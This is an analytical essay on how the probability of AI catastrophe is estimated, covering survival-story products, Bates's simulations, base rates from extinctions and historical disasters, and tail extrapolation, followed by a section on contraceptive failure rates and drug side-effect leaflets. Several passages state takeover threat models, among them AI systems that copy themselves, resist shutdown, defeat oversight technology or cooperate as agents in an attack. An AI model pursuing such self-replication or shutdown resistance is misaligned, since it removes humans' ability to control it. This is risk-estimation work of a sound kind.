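Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* starts from the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and lists four ways this could be false. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau), or humanity could ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems could have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy us (oversight).

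Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, one for each safeguard. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and each coin after the first is tossed only if the one before it landed tails. Destruction requires four tails, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. They calculate this probability for several imaginary people. The table shows the chance each person gives to each safeguard and the resulting chance of destruction.

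| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as the difference in their chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three. Another imaginary person gives each safeguard a 5 to 25 percent chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues put that person's chance of destruction at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 32 percent.

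The pessimist's result is another source for "a 65 percent chance of major global disaster", but it refers to a different event from the other sources. "Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The time frame is a few thousand years. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, a 65.6 percent chance would be less than 0.04 percent a year and about 0.9 percent by 2050. The danger would more likely be concentrated in the period when powerful systems first appear, but the paper gives no date for that.

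The long time frame explains much of the pessimism about the safeguards. A technical obstacle that lasts until 2070 may not last until the year 4000, and a ban has to hold under every government that might gain from breaking it. The paper's main argument against relying on oversight is that small risks accumulate. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in a thousand years would be 63 percent. AI could also help people improve their safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when AI's new abilities outpace those safeguards.

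The percentages in the table are illustrations. Cappelen and colleagues estimate only that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To support this, they suppose that the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. That leaves at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping the overall risk below 5 percent requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works. They think optimists would struggle to justify such confidence. But an optimist needs to be confident about only one safeguard. Someone who gives alignment a 95 percent chance of working and the other three safeguards 50 percent each gets a risk of 0.6 percent. They might be that confident about alignment because they agree with LeCun that intelligence brings no desire to dominate.

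Listing ways to survive shifts the burden of proof to skeptics. They can easily call a story about AI taking over speculative, but now they have to defend stories that are speculative too, such as a worldwide ban that lasts for millennia. The method still has the problem with long chains, because it also multiplies the probabilities of several failures. Someone who doesn't fully imagine a world where research bans and alignment have both failed will be too hopeful about oversight and will underestimate the risk. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50 percent chance of success would halve any of the results in the table.

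The safeguards can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system that can defeat the technology destroys humanity. Better oversight makes a ban less likely here, so a forecaster can't change one probability in the product and assume that the others stay the same.

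### The essay with a 1.6 percent headline

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates also used his survey to argue that forecasters who multiply one best guess for each step overlook how unsure they are about those guesses. His headline result was a risk of 1.6 percent. He entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose central estimate was 15 percent and which said that an estimate as low as 3 percent would greatly change its plans.

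The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. Bates took the 42 answers to each of his six questions, drew one answer at random for each question, and multiplied the six. He repeated this 5,000 times, and each product was one simulated risk. Low draws affect the product more than high ones. For example, multiplying four steps at 60 percent by one at 10 percent gives about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that unchanged. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, while about a twentieth were 50 percent or higher.

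The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean. To find the geometric mean of two numbers, one multiplies them and takes the square root, and for 5,000 numbers one takes the 5,000th root. An example with two equally likely worlds shows the effect. If the risk is 1 percent in one and 35 percent in the other, the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.35), or 5.9 percent. The arithmetic mean is 18 percent. (Bates actually averages the odds and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 6.9 percent here.)

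Among 200 such worlds, 100 of each kind, one would expect 1 + 35 = 36 catastrophes, so the probability to bet on is 18 percent. Someone who sold one ticket per world for 6 cents, each paying a dollar if that world had a catastrophe, would collect $12 and expect to pay out $36. The simulations show that the overall probability can't be 1.6 percent. If a twentieth of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 percent. The arithmetic mean of all the simulations was about 9.6 percent.

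Uncertainty about the steps does not lower that mean either. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. If a step's chance is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, using 50 percent gives the same overall probability. (The survey's 18.7 percent is higher than 9.6 because Bates averaged the answers for each step as odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100 percent.) So the simulations show how widely the risk could vary, and the fall to 1.6 percent comes from the kind of average Bates chose.

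One of Bates's two defences is that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for combining forecasts, though he doesn't insist on it. An arithmetic mean barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives 1 percent from one who gives 0.01 percent, even though the second forecaster's probability is a hundred times lower. This argument is reasonable when several people judge the same world from the same evidence. But his essay presents the simulations as different worlds we might be living in, and for those the arithmetic mean is right.

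His other defence is that "means are misleading", whichever average is used. He writes that even 1.6 percent is not a low risk, since he would think very hard before donating bone marrow if it carried that chance of killing him. He wants funders to notice that the best plan for a dangerous world differs from the best plan for a safe one, so it is useful to find out which one we live in.

The example of the two worlds with risks of 1 and 35 percent supports him on this. Suppose people could remove the danger completely by making a sacrifice they consider as bad as a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If they can't tell which world they are in, they should make the sacrifice, because the average risk is 18 percent. If they could find out first, they would make it only in the dangerous world and accept the 1 percent risk in the other, for an average loss equivalent to a 5.5 percent risk. Knowing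 which world they are in is therefore worth 4.5 percentage points of risk, a benefit that can't be worked out from the 18 percent figure alone.

The greater weakness is that each simulation combines answers from different people, as if a person's view of one step had nothing to do with their view of the next. In fact, people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. If one respondent gives every step 90 percent and another gives every step 10 percent, multiplying each person's own answers gives 53 percent and one in a million, which average about 27 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to less than 2 percent. This is the same mistake as multiplying the 50s in the example of the careless and careful worlds. When Bates later multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the geometric mean rose only to about 2.3 percent, but the arithmetic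 mean rose from about 9.6 to about 17.3 percent.

Bates acknowledges that the excess of low-risk worlds also depends on treating the disaster as a chain of steps that must all happen. In a simulation of several separate routes to disaster, one high draw would make the total high, however low the others were. The 42 people who answered his questions did not have to say which of the two structures they thought was right.

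## Estimating from past extinctions and disasters

Carlsmith and Bates relied on people's judgments about each step towards disaster. Another approach starts from the rate at which similar events ended in disaster in the past. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff did this for AI that surpasses humans. His estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on what he compared AI with.

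### One event, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single future event, one must first put it in a suitable class. But any event belongs to many classes, which usually have different base rates. Hájek's example is John Smith, an Englishman aged 50 with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of Englishmen aged 50 live to 61, but only 20 percent of people with consumption live another 11 years. Both rates are correct, and further counting won't show which of them is Smith's chance. Counting only Englishmen aged 50 with consumption doesn't settle the question, because Smith may also be rich or have long-lived parents. Each added fact makes the people in the class more like him but leaves fewer of them, until he is the only member and there is no one else from whom to estimate a rate.

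*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates the question of whether each event has one true probability from that of how to choose among reference classes that give different answers. It argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. This is easier to accept if a probability is only a model's prediction, because two models can then give Smith different chances without contradiction. An insurer setting Smith's premium must still choose between the models.

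Some reference classes are clearly better than others. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) retells a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. A woman at his club in Washington took him for an attendant because of his race. His clothes would have been a better guide, since attendants wore uniforms and members wore dinner dress. We can reject race as the reference class here because we know how clubs work, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI systems more capable than people would behave.

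### When a more capable species arrives

Freitas-Groff looked for classes that superhuman AI could plausibly belong to and that have a rate he could count or at least estimate. He converted the rates to three time frames: ten years, fifty years, and the whole existence of the new thing. He then averaged them, with equal weights by default, lower weights for near-duplicates, and higher weights for comparisons he found convincing. The weights are his own judgment, and he invites readers to change them.

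He gave the most weight to the arrival of a species far more capable than those already there. After humans spread across the world, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out, as did 67 percent of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species). But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have not driven anything to extinction. He therefore also divided these percentages by the number of great ape species, and separately by the number of primate species.

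| Newly capable group | Megafauna species lost | Megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% | 67% |
| Average great ape | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| Average primate | 0.11% | 0.93% |

All six figures come from the same extinctions, but the answer depends on whether superhuman AI is more like a human or like a typical ape, so the reference class problem arises again within a single class. Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new herbivores did not raise it, which gives the bottom of his range.

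The conversion to fifty years matters just as much. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so an AI that moved at the same speed would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. But AI may move much faster, so Freitas-Groff also measured time by the number of computations performed. He assumed that superhuman AI would perform at least as many computations in fifty years as humans did up to the death of the megafauna. The 67 percent figure is unchanged when time is measured in computations, but falls to about zero when it is measured in calendar years.

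Over fifty years, the whole class runs from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 percent. The arithmetic mean is the one to bet on, as with Bates's simulated worlds. (These figures are from Freitas-Groff's summary. His detailed section gives 8.24 and 0.907 percent for the same fifty years.)

Estimates also vary among narrower classes. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* breaks down the losses of large mammals by weight and region. Among mammals of 50 to 150 kilograms, roughly human size, 36 percent of species disappeared, compared with 79 percent of those over a tonne. The loss was 67 percent in and around Australia but only 5 percent in southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. If this pattern carries over to AI, a sudden arrival would be far more dangerous than a gradual one.

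Steinhardt, who studies AI at Berkeley, also explains why most predators never drive their prey to extinction. When prey becomes scarce, the predators starve and the prey recovers. Humans escaped this limit because they could eat other things. Current AI systems depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, so for now they resemble a predator that would starve without its prey. People would lose this protection if machines could do that work themselves.

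### New inventions and predicted disasters

Freitas-Groff also treated AI as one more invention that might have looked threatening when it was new. None of the earlier ones caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the chance zero for the next. He used a standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which works as if one had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next is

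0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Nine harmless inventions give 5 percent, and 81 give 0.6 percent. Those are close to his own figures for broad categories of invention and for individual inventions, so the estimate depends largely on how finely he divides the history of technology. The data don't rule out much higher rates either. If each of nine inventions had a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 1 percent chance of surviving all nine. (Drug trials use a similar rule for side effects that no patient has had.)

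Scientists have used data to estimate the chance of extinction from a third class of threats, which includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks.

| Class | Range over 50 years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species arises | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| A threatening invention appears | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| A known extinction threat | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |

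The arithmetic mean for a new species is more than 1,200 times the mean for a known threat. Freitas-Groff expects the known threats to be too low a benchmark, because an AI system with goals, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the survivors. But he thinks they could also be too high, because scientists have established how an asteroid could kill everyone but not how AI could.

His estimates for losing control are much higher than those for extinction. Humans now use about half of the world's land, and governments and companies hold much of its wealth. From comparisons like these, he estimates that superhuman AI would control an average of 16 to 26 percent of the resources now available to people. This figure is mostly a share rather than a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 or 10 percent from the AI Impacts surveys.

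### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Another approach counts past disasters without first deciding what AI resembles. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023) combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. Since 1500, six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in less than a decade. Those eleven events amount to a rate of about 2 percent a year.

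Steinhardt puts the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.2 percent a year. The deadliest of the eleven, the Second World War, killed only about 3 percent, so he extrapolated from the pattern he observed, that events become rarer in proportion to the share of people they kill. His full list, which goes back to 230 BC, has two events above 10 percent, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Two in about 2,250 years is a little under 0.1 percent a year, though the records for earlier centuries are worse and may omit others.

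These two rates give a risk of roughly 2 to 5 percent over the 24 years to 2050. LEAP's experts gave 4.2 percent for a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including AI, which is within this historical range. They may expect AI to add risk while better medicine and food supplies reduce it.

The last event on the list ended in 1945. At 2 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without such an event is about one in five, so the gap alone doesn't show that the world has become safer. Steinhardt thinks better food production has probably reduced famines permanently, but he is less confident that major wars will stay rare.

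He then looked for what these disasters and past animal extinctions had in common. The main causes were very large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims hadn't adapted to, and organized groups of people seeking land or power. None of the human catastrophes on his list came directly from a new technology. The novelty of AI is therefore a poor reason to expect disaster. The risk depends on whether AI shares the features that made other things deadly.

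Steinhardt thinks AI shares several of these features. Like a pathogen, an AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly, in its case to new data. It could also be trained to cooperate in very large groups, while humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. The Hugging Face attack, which involved roughly 700 agents, is early evidence of such cooperation. The resemblance to a pathogen is weaker, because a virus copies itself inside its victims, while an AI system needs computers that people can switch off. AI might also prevent catastrophes, for instance by helping to reduce famine.

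Steinhardt uses history to estimate a 5 percent base rate, over 25 years, for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points, a figure based on his own judgment. No earlier technology could adapt, copy itself and cooperate in groups, so there is no historical base rate for the class of technologies that fits AI best.

### Whether a poor base rate is better than none

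Critics reject such estimates because no worldwide AI disaster has ever happened. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), there are no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that putting a number on speculation makes it look like evidence. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on the risk of an alien invasion.

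Another complaint is that each side picks the class that supports its view. A worried person cites the extinction of the mammoths, a skeptic cites the many inventions that people feared for no good reason, and counting past cases doesn't settle their disagreement about AI. Forecasters call this "reference-class tennis". Yudkowsky has objected that an appeal to past cases can also end an argument too early, because someone who insists on their chosen class can dismiss every detail about AI as wishful or fearful thinking.

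Defenders reply that people forecast badly when they rely on the details of a case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic. Tetlock has also found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep countering one of his classes with another, but he thinks some classes are more plausible than others. He also finds it useful to see which class a person needs to reach a given probability. Of his comparisons, only the one with megafauna gives a chance of extinction well above 50 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent therefore has to explain why AI would be even deadlier to humans than humans were to megafauna such as mammoths.

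The defenders of base rates draw their best evidence from fields with many similar cases, such as estimating how long projects take. That evidence doesn't show that a base rate drawn from the extinction of mammoths or the invention of gunpowder improves a forecast about AI. But if the critics are right that nothing in history resembles superhuman AI, skeptics of AI risk can't cite the harmlessness of earlier inventions as evidence that AI is safe.

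I think the defenders are right that these counts are worth having, but mainly as a check on extreme claims. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is a reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but it doesn't show whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent, and most of the disagreement among forecasters is in that part of the range.

### Who is left to count

Counting extinctions has a further difficulty for our own species, because anyone who looks at their own species' record will find that it survived, whatever the risk was. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. A species would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting that long if the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 100,000 a year, and an 82 percent chance if it were 1 in a million. Survival therefore seems to favor the lower risk by about six to one, but nobody would be here to do this calculation if humans had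 died out.

Whether this cancels the evidence depends on what we assume. Imagine 2,000 species like ours, half of them facing the higher risk and half the lower. About 140 of the first thousand and 820 of the second would survive, so a survivor should still think it more likely that it faced the lower risk. If instead all 2,000 faced the same unknown risk, some would survive whether that risk was high or low, and it is much less clear what they could learn from being alive.

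A better approach is to look at other species, because we would still be here to count their extinctions. Steinhardt gives a rate of about one extinction per species per million years in the fossil record. Freitas-Groff lists estimates for extinct relatives of modern humans, such as Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, that range from 0.6 to 5 in a million per year. Even the highest estimate implies only about a 0.01 percent chance of extinction by 2050. The natural risk therefore seems low, although these rates don't measure dangers that people create.

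The problem is more serious for the class of inventions. Nobody could have recorded an invention that killed everyone, so the count was guaranteed to be zero. Freitas-Groff thinks recent man-made threats have not existed long enough to distort the record much. But a short record is also weak evidence of safety. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026.

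The difficulty is mostly absent for smaller catastrophes. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of humanity, but many people survived to record it, so Steinhardt's rates for catastrophes that kill 1 or 10 percent of humanity should be nearly free of this bias.

### From small losses to very large ones

The most relevant class would be harm from AI itself. Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents, but at most a few dozen of them involved deaths, and fewer than ten is the more reasonable count. He fitted several standard curves to the death tolls and extended them to eight billion deaths. Some curves gave an annual chance of zero for a toll that large. The Pareto curve, which allows for rare but enormous events, gave between 0.002 and 0.01 percent. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, and he says the method is poorly suited to the problem.

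*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer for a given amount of use, while the largest losses from a single incident are rising. It also cites a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. If both trends continue, counting incidents would be misleading. The total could rise only because more people use AI, or the rate could fall while the danger shifts to a few very large events. A useful record would therefore include how much people use AI, how severe each incident was, and any near misses.

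Insurers already estimate losses larger than any they have seen. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits curves to smaller cyber losses and extends them to events up to 1,000 times as large as the largest in its data, the MOVEit mass data theft of 2023. The curves seem to predict fewer huge losses than another list of cyber disasters contains, but most of the losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004. The analysis also couldn't clearly rule out other curves, under which huge losses would be even rarer. Cyber insurers can't be sure which curve is right, even though they have far more data than anyone has on AI deaths.

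Because there is so little data on AI, modelers use data from other technologies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no usable record of AI catastrophes and recommends cloud outages and similar software failures as substitutes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the known failures of an older technology, such as warehouse machinery, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. Experts choose that chance, then revise it as incidents accumulate. This method is sensible for pricing ordinary losses, but its estimates for the largest losses are still mostly the experts' guesses.

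Estimates for very large disasters depend heavily on how quickly disasters are assumed to become rarer as the death toll rises. LEAP's forecasts implied that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an AI disaster only 1.7 times rarer. In Steinhardt's data, disasters that kill 1 percent of humanity are about four times rarer than those that kill 0.1 percent. If AI disasters became four times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the experts' 62 percent for the smaller event would imply less than a 0.005 percent chance of 800 million deaths by 2050, instead of their 2 percent. The experts probably expect the largest AI disasters to have different causes from ordinary accidents.

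*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that behaves normally until some quantity crosses a threshold, then changes suddenly and does enormous damage. The chance of extreme damage is then close to the chance of crossing the threshold. Similarly, an engineer learns more about a coming flood by measuring the water level behind a dam than by counting small leaks. For AI, the equivalent of the water level might be whether systems can copy themselves and resist being shut down, which testers can measure before anyone dies.

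Extrapolation is easiest to defend when the event being estimated has the same cause as the recorded events and is not too much larger. A good record of AI-related power failures that killed up to a thousand people could support a cautious estimate for one that kills ten thousand. A disaster that kills 800 million people would be 80,000 times larger than that, and a power failure is unlikely to cause it.

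## How contraceptive failure and drug side effects are measured

About 7 percent of American women who start the contraceptive pill and keep using it become pregnant within a year. For women who follow the instructions exactly, the usual figure is 0.3 percent. Nobody can estimate the probability of a worldwide AI disaster by counting past cases, as researchers can with pregnancies among thousands of pill users. But even those researchers have to decide who counts as a user, how long to follow her and how to treat her data if she stops taking the pill.

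### Perfect and typical use

Trussell (2011), in *Contraceptive failure in the United States*, defines perfect use as using a method consistently and according to the directions. Typical use includes missed pills and times when a couple didn't use a condom. Surveys count a woman as using a method if she thinks she is, so typical use can include a woman who says she is on the pill although she ran out months ago. The typical-use failure rate for the pill therefore reflects both how well the drug works and how people take it.

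The American failure rates come mainly from the National Survey of Family Growth, which interviews a nationally representative sample about their pregnancies and contraception. Trussell put the pill's failure rate with typical use at 9 percent, based on interviews from 1995 and 2002. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) lists the current published estimate as 7 percent. That estimate comes from interviews in 2006 to 2010, so the best available figure is at least 16 years old.

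Many women don't tell interviewers about their abortions, so the survey alone would miss many failures. Researchers correct for this with surveys of abortion patients. Women may also say they were using contraception when they became pregnant, even if they weren't, so that they can blame the method. Trussell found evidence for this in the 1995 survey, where the uncorrected failure rate for intrauterine devices (IUDs) was 3.7 percent. Clinical trials had found much lower rates, and forgetting to use the device is unlikely to explain the difference, because a doctor puts it in place. Missing abortions make the estimate too low and false claims of use make it too high, and Trussell judged that the missing abortions matter more.

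The 0.3 percent for perfect use is less certain than it looks. Some trials of the pill had found no pregnancies and others a few, so Trussell "set" the rate at a very low level. He couldn't average the published rates, because nearly all of them divided the pregnancies that occurred during perfect use by all the time that women used the method, instead of only the time they used it perfectly. If women use a method perfectly for half of 100 years of combined use, and one of them becomes pregnant during that half, the correct rate is 2 per 100 years, but this calculation gives 1. A recent review, *Estetrol/drospirenone for combined oral contraception*, gives a 0.09 percent risk of pregnancy per four-week cycle among women who reported taking every pill of one newer brand. That is about 1.2 percent over 13 cycles, four times the usual figure, though some of these women may have forgotten that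 they missed a pill.

Rates for typical use vary much more. According to slides from FIAPAC, an association of abortion and contraception professionals, the typical-use rate for the pill was 2 percent in France and Australia but 9 percent in the United States. The slides attribute the difference to how faithfully women took the pill. Two trials of the estetrol pill found 2.65 pregnancies per 100 years of use in North America but 0.47 in Europe and Russia. Within the United States, the Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved* puts the first-year failure rate for all reversible methods combined at 5 percent among women without children, 14 percent among women with one child and 15 percent among women with more. Like Hájek's John Smith, a woman who wants to know her own risk belongs to several classes with different rates.

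Sanders and colleagues followed women in Salt Lake City who received free contraceptives, with pills supplied three months at a time. Only 1.9 percent of those who chose the pill became pregnant while using it in the first year. The free supplies probably helped, but the women had also come to a clinic for contraception, and most said they would be very unhappy to become pregnant. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gap between 1.9 and 7 percent the program caused. Sanders and colleagues suggest treating their results as a best case.

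### The Pearl Index and the life table

The simplest measure of failure is the Pearl Index, named after the biologist Raymond Pearl, who described it in 1933:

Pearl Index = 100 × pregnancies / woman-years of use

A woman-year is one woman using the method for one year. In Salt Lake City, 1,065 women started on the pill, and 20 became pregnant in the first year. But 345 stopped or changed methods during that year and 99 lost touch, so the group used the pill for only 8,006 months, or 667 woman-years. The Pearl Index is 100 × 20 / 667, or 3.0. The 1.9 percent figure is lower because it is the same 20 pregnancies divided by all 1,065 women, including those who took the pill for a few weeks.

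The index is seriously flawed because it depends on how long a study lasts. A study of 100 women for one year and a study of 25 women for four years both cover 100 woman-years, but they would give different results. Couples who are very fertile, have sex often or use the method carelessly tend to conceive early and leave the study. The remaining couples have a lower risk, so the index falls as the study goes on.

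Mauck, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Contraceptive efficacy should primarily be measured using life table pregnancy rates*, illustrate this with 500 imaginary women. Fifteen conceive in the first four-week cycle, 13 in the second and only one in the twenty-sixth. The Pearl Index is 39.0 after one cycle, 19.9 after 13 and 15.8 after 26, although more women are pregnant each time. (Mauck and colleagues add that the index would rise if the risk were the same in every cycle. In fact it would stay the same, because pregnancies and exposure would grow in proportion.)

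A life table avoids the problem by treating each cycle separately. In the first cycle 15 of 500 women conceive, so 97.0 percent get through it. In the second, 13 of the remaining 485 conceive, so 97.3 percent get through. The chance of getting through both is 0.970 × 0.973, or 94.4 percent, which makes the chance of pregnancy 5.6 percent. In general, if *f*₁ is the share who conceive in the first cycle, *f*₂ the share in the second, and so on, then

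chance of pregnancy within *k* cycles = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₖ)

After 26 cycles the result is 26.4 percent. The calculation includes each woman only until she stops using the method, so the result applies to someone who continues using it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has nevertheless favored the Pearl Index since 2017. The label of the contraceptive gel Phexxi shows how confusing the index can be. In a seven-cycle trial, 13.7 percent of users became pregnant, as calculated by the life-table method, but the label also gives a Pearl Index of 27.5. Many readers would take that for a 27.5 percent chance of pregnancy in a year. The chance would be 24 percent if the risk stayed constant, and it is probably lower because the most fertile couples conceive first. Two of the four authors who want the FDA to stop favoring the index work for Daré Bioscience, which develops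 contraceptives, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

The published three-year results from Salt Lake City need care for a similar reason. Sanders and colleagues give a cumulative failure rate of 3.0 percent for the pill. They call it a life-table rate, but it equals the 32 pregnancies over three years divided by the 1,065 women who started, only 35 percent of whom were still on the pill at the end. Nine of the 601 women who began the second year conceived, as did 3 of the 305 who began the third. Multiplying the chances of getting through each year gives

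1 − (1 − 20/1,065)(1 − 9/601)(1 − 3/305) = 0.043

or 4.3 percent. This is closer to what a woman should expect if she stays on the pill for all three years, and it is still somewhat too low because women also left partway through each year.

A pill's measured failure rate can rise even when its hormones stay the same. The FIAPAC slides list two American pills with identical doses, approved in 1982 and 2003, whose trials found Pearl Indices of 0.51 and 1.98. Later trials tested for pregnancy more often and more accurately, and they enrolled a wider range of women, so the higher index is not evidence that the pill itself has become less effective.

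### What "93 percent effective" means

CHAM's hospital guide for patients, *Effectiveness Rate of Birth Control Methods*, gives the pill's effectiveness as 93 percent, meaning that about 93 of 100 typical users don't become pregnant in the first year. The other 7 percent is the chance of pregnancy over that whole year, not each time a woman has sex.

The pill is 93 percent effective but prevents 92 percent of the pregnancies that would occur without contraception. The same guide says that using no birth control "works about 15% of the time", since about 85 of 100 sexually active women would conceive in a year. The pill reduces those 85 pregnancies to 7, so it prevents 78 of them. The difference is larger for weaker methods. A cervical cap at the bottom of the guide's range is 68 percent effective but prevents only 53 of 85 pregnancies, or 62 percent.

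The 85 percent is also an estimate. Trussell notes that only about 40 percent of married couples who use no contraception, but want to avoid pregnancy, conceive within a year. Many of them probably use nothing because they know they are unlikely to conceive, so the 40 percent would understate the risk for a fertile couple who gave up the pill.

If every user had the same 7 percent risk every year, the formula for annual risk would give a 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52 percent, chance of at least one pregnancy in ten years. The ten-year figure is lower if risk varies between users. If half of users had a 1 percent risk each year and half had 13 percent, the first-year average would still be 7 percent, but over ten years 10 percent of the lower-risk half and 75 percent of the higher-risk half would conceive, or 42 percent overall. If nine in ten users had a 1 percent risk each year and the tenth had 61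 percent, the first-year average would again be 7 percent, but the ten-year figure would be only 19 percent.

We can't distinguish between these possibilities from a single year's rate. In Salt Lake City, the share of pill users who conceived fell from 1.9 percent in the first year to 1.5 and then 1.0 percent among those who continued. The decline fits a mixture of careful and careless users, but it could easily be chance, since there were only three pregnancies in the last year. It could also arise because women become less fertile with age and may get better at remembering their pills.

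Contraceptive Technology's *Contraceptive efficacy* reports that a typical woman who used reversible methods continuously from age 15 to 45 would have 1.8 contraceptive failures. This figure can exceed one because it is an average number of failures rather than a probability, and some women would have four failures while others would have none.

### What a drug causes and what would have happened anyway

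Most pregnancies on the pill result from a failure of the pill or from how women took it. It is harder to tell whether a new drug caused a headache, because people also get headaches without it. A trial therefore randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 patients on the drug report headaches, compared with 40 of 1,000 on the placebo. The background rate is 4 percent, and the drug adds about 1 percentage point. If the patients are typical, four-fifths of those who report headaches on the drug would have had them anyway.

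Package leaflets in the European Union usually leave out the background rate. *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets* describes a survey in which health science students read part of a leaflet for a contraceptive pill. The leaflet listed depression and weight gain among side effects that affect more than 1 in 100 women. When asked how often the pill causes depression or mood disorder, all 22 students in one group repeated the listed frequency. That answer doesn't follow from the leaflet, which doesn't include the number of women who become depressed without the pill. For *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* (2018), Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues gave 397 laypeople one of four leaflets for an imaginary drug. People understood the side effects better with alternatives to the standard leaflet.

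The leaflets also translate frequencies into words. The European Union uses five standard terms:

| Term | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | From 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | From 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | From 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Patients who don't know these definitions think the words mean much higher chances. A systematic review, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, reports an experiment with 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2 percent on average, while those who read a number estimated it at 8.1 percent. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0 and 2.1 percent.

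The official upper limit for "rare" is 0.1 percent, so the patients who read the word overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180. Those who read the number still overestimated it by a factor of at least 21, perhaps because a few very high guesses raised the average.

The wording may also affect what patients do. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of seven such comparisons, found that words had a larger effect than numbers on whether people would take a drug. The decisions were hypothetical, but patients at home read the same words in real leaflets.

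### When nobody in the trial has the side effect

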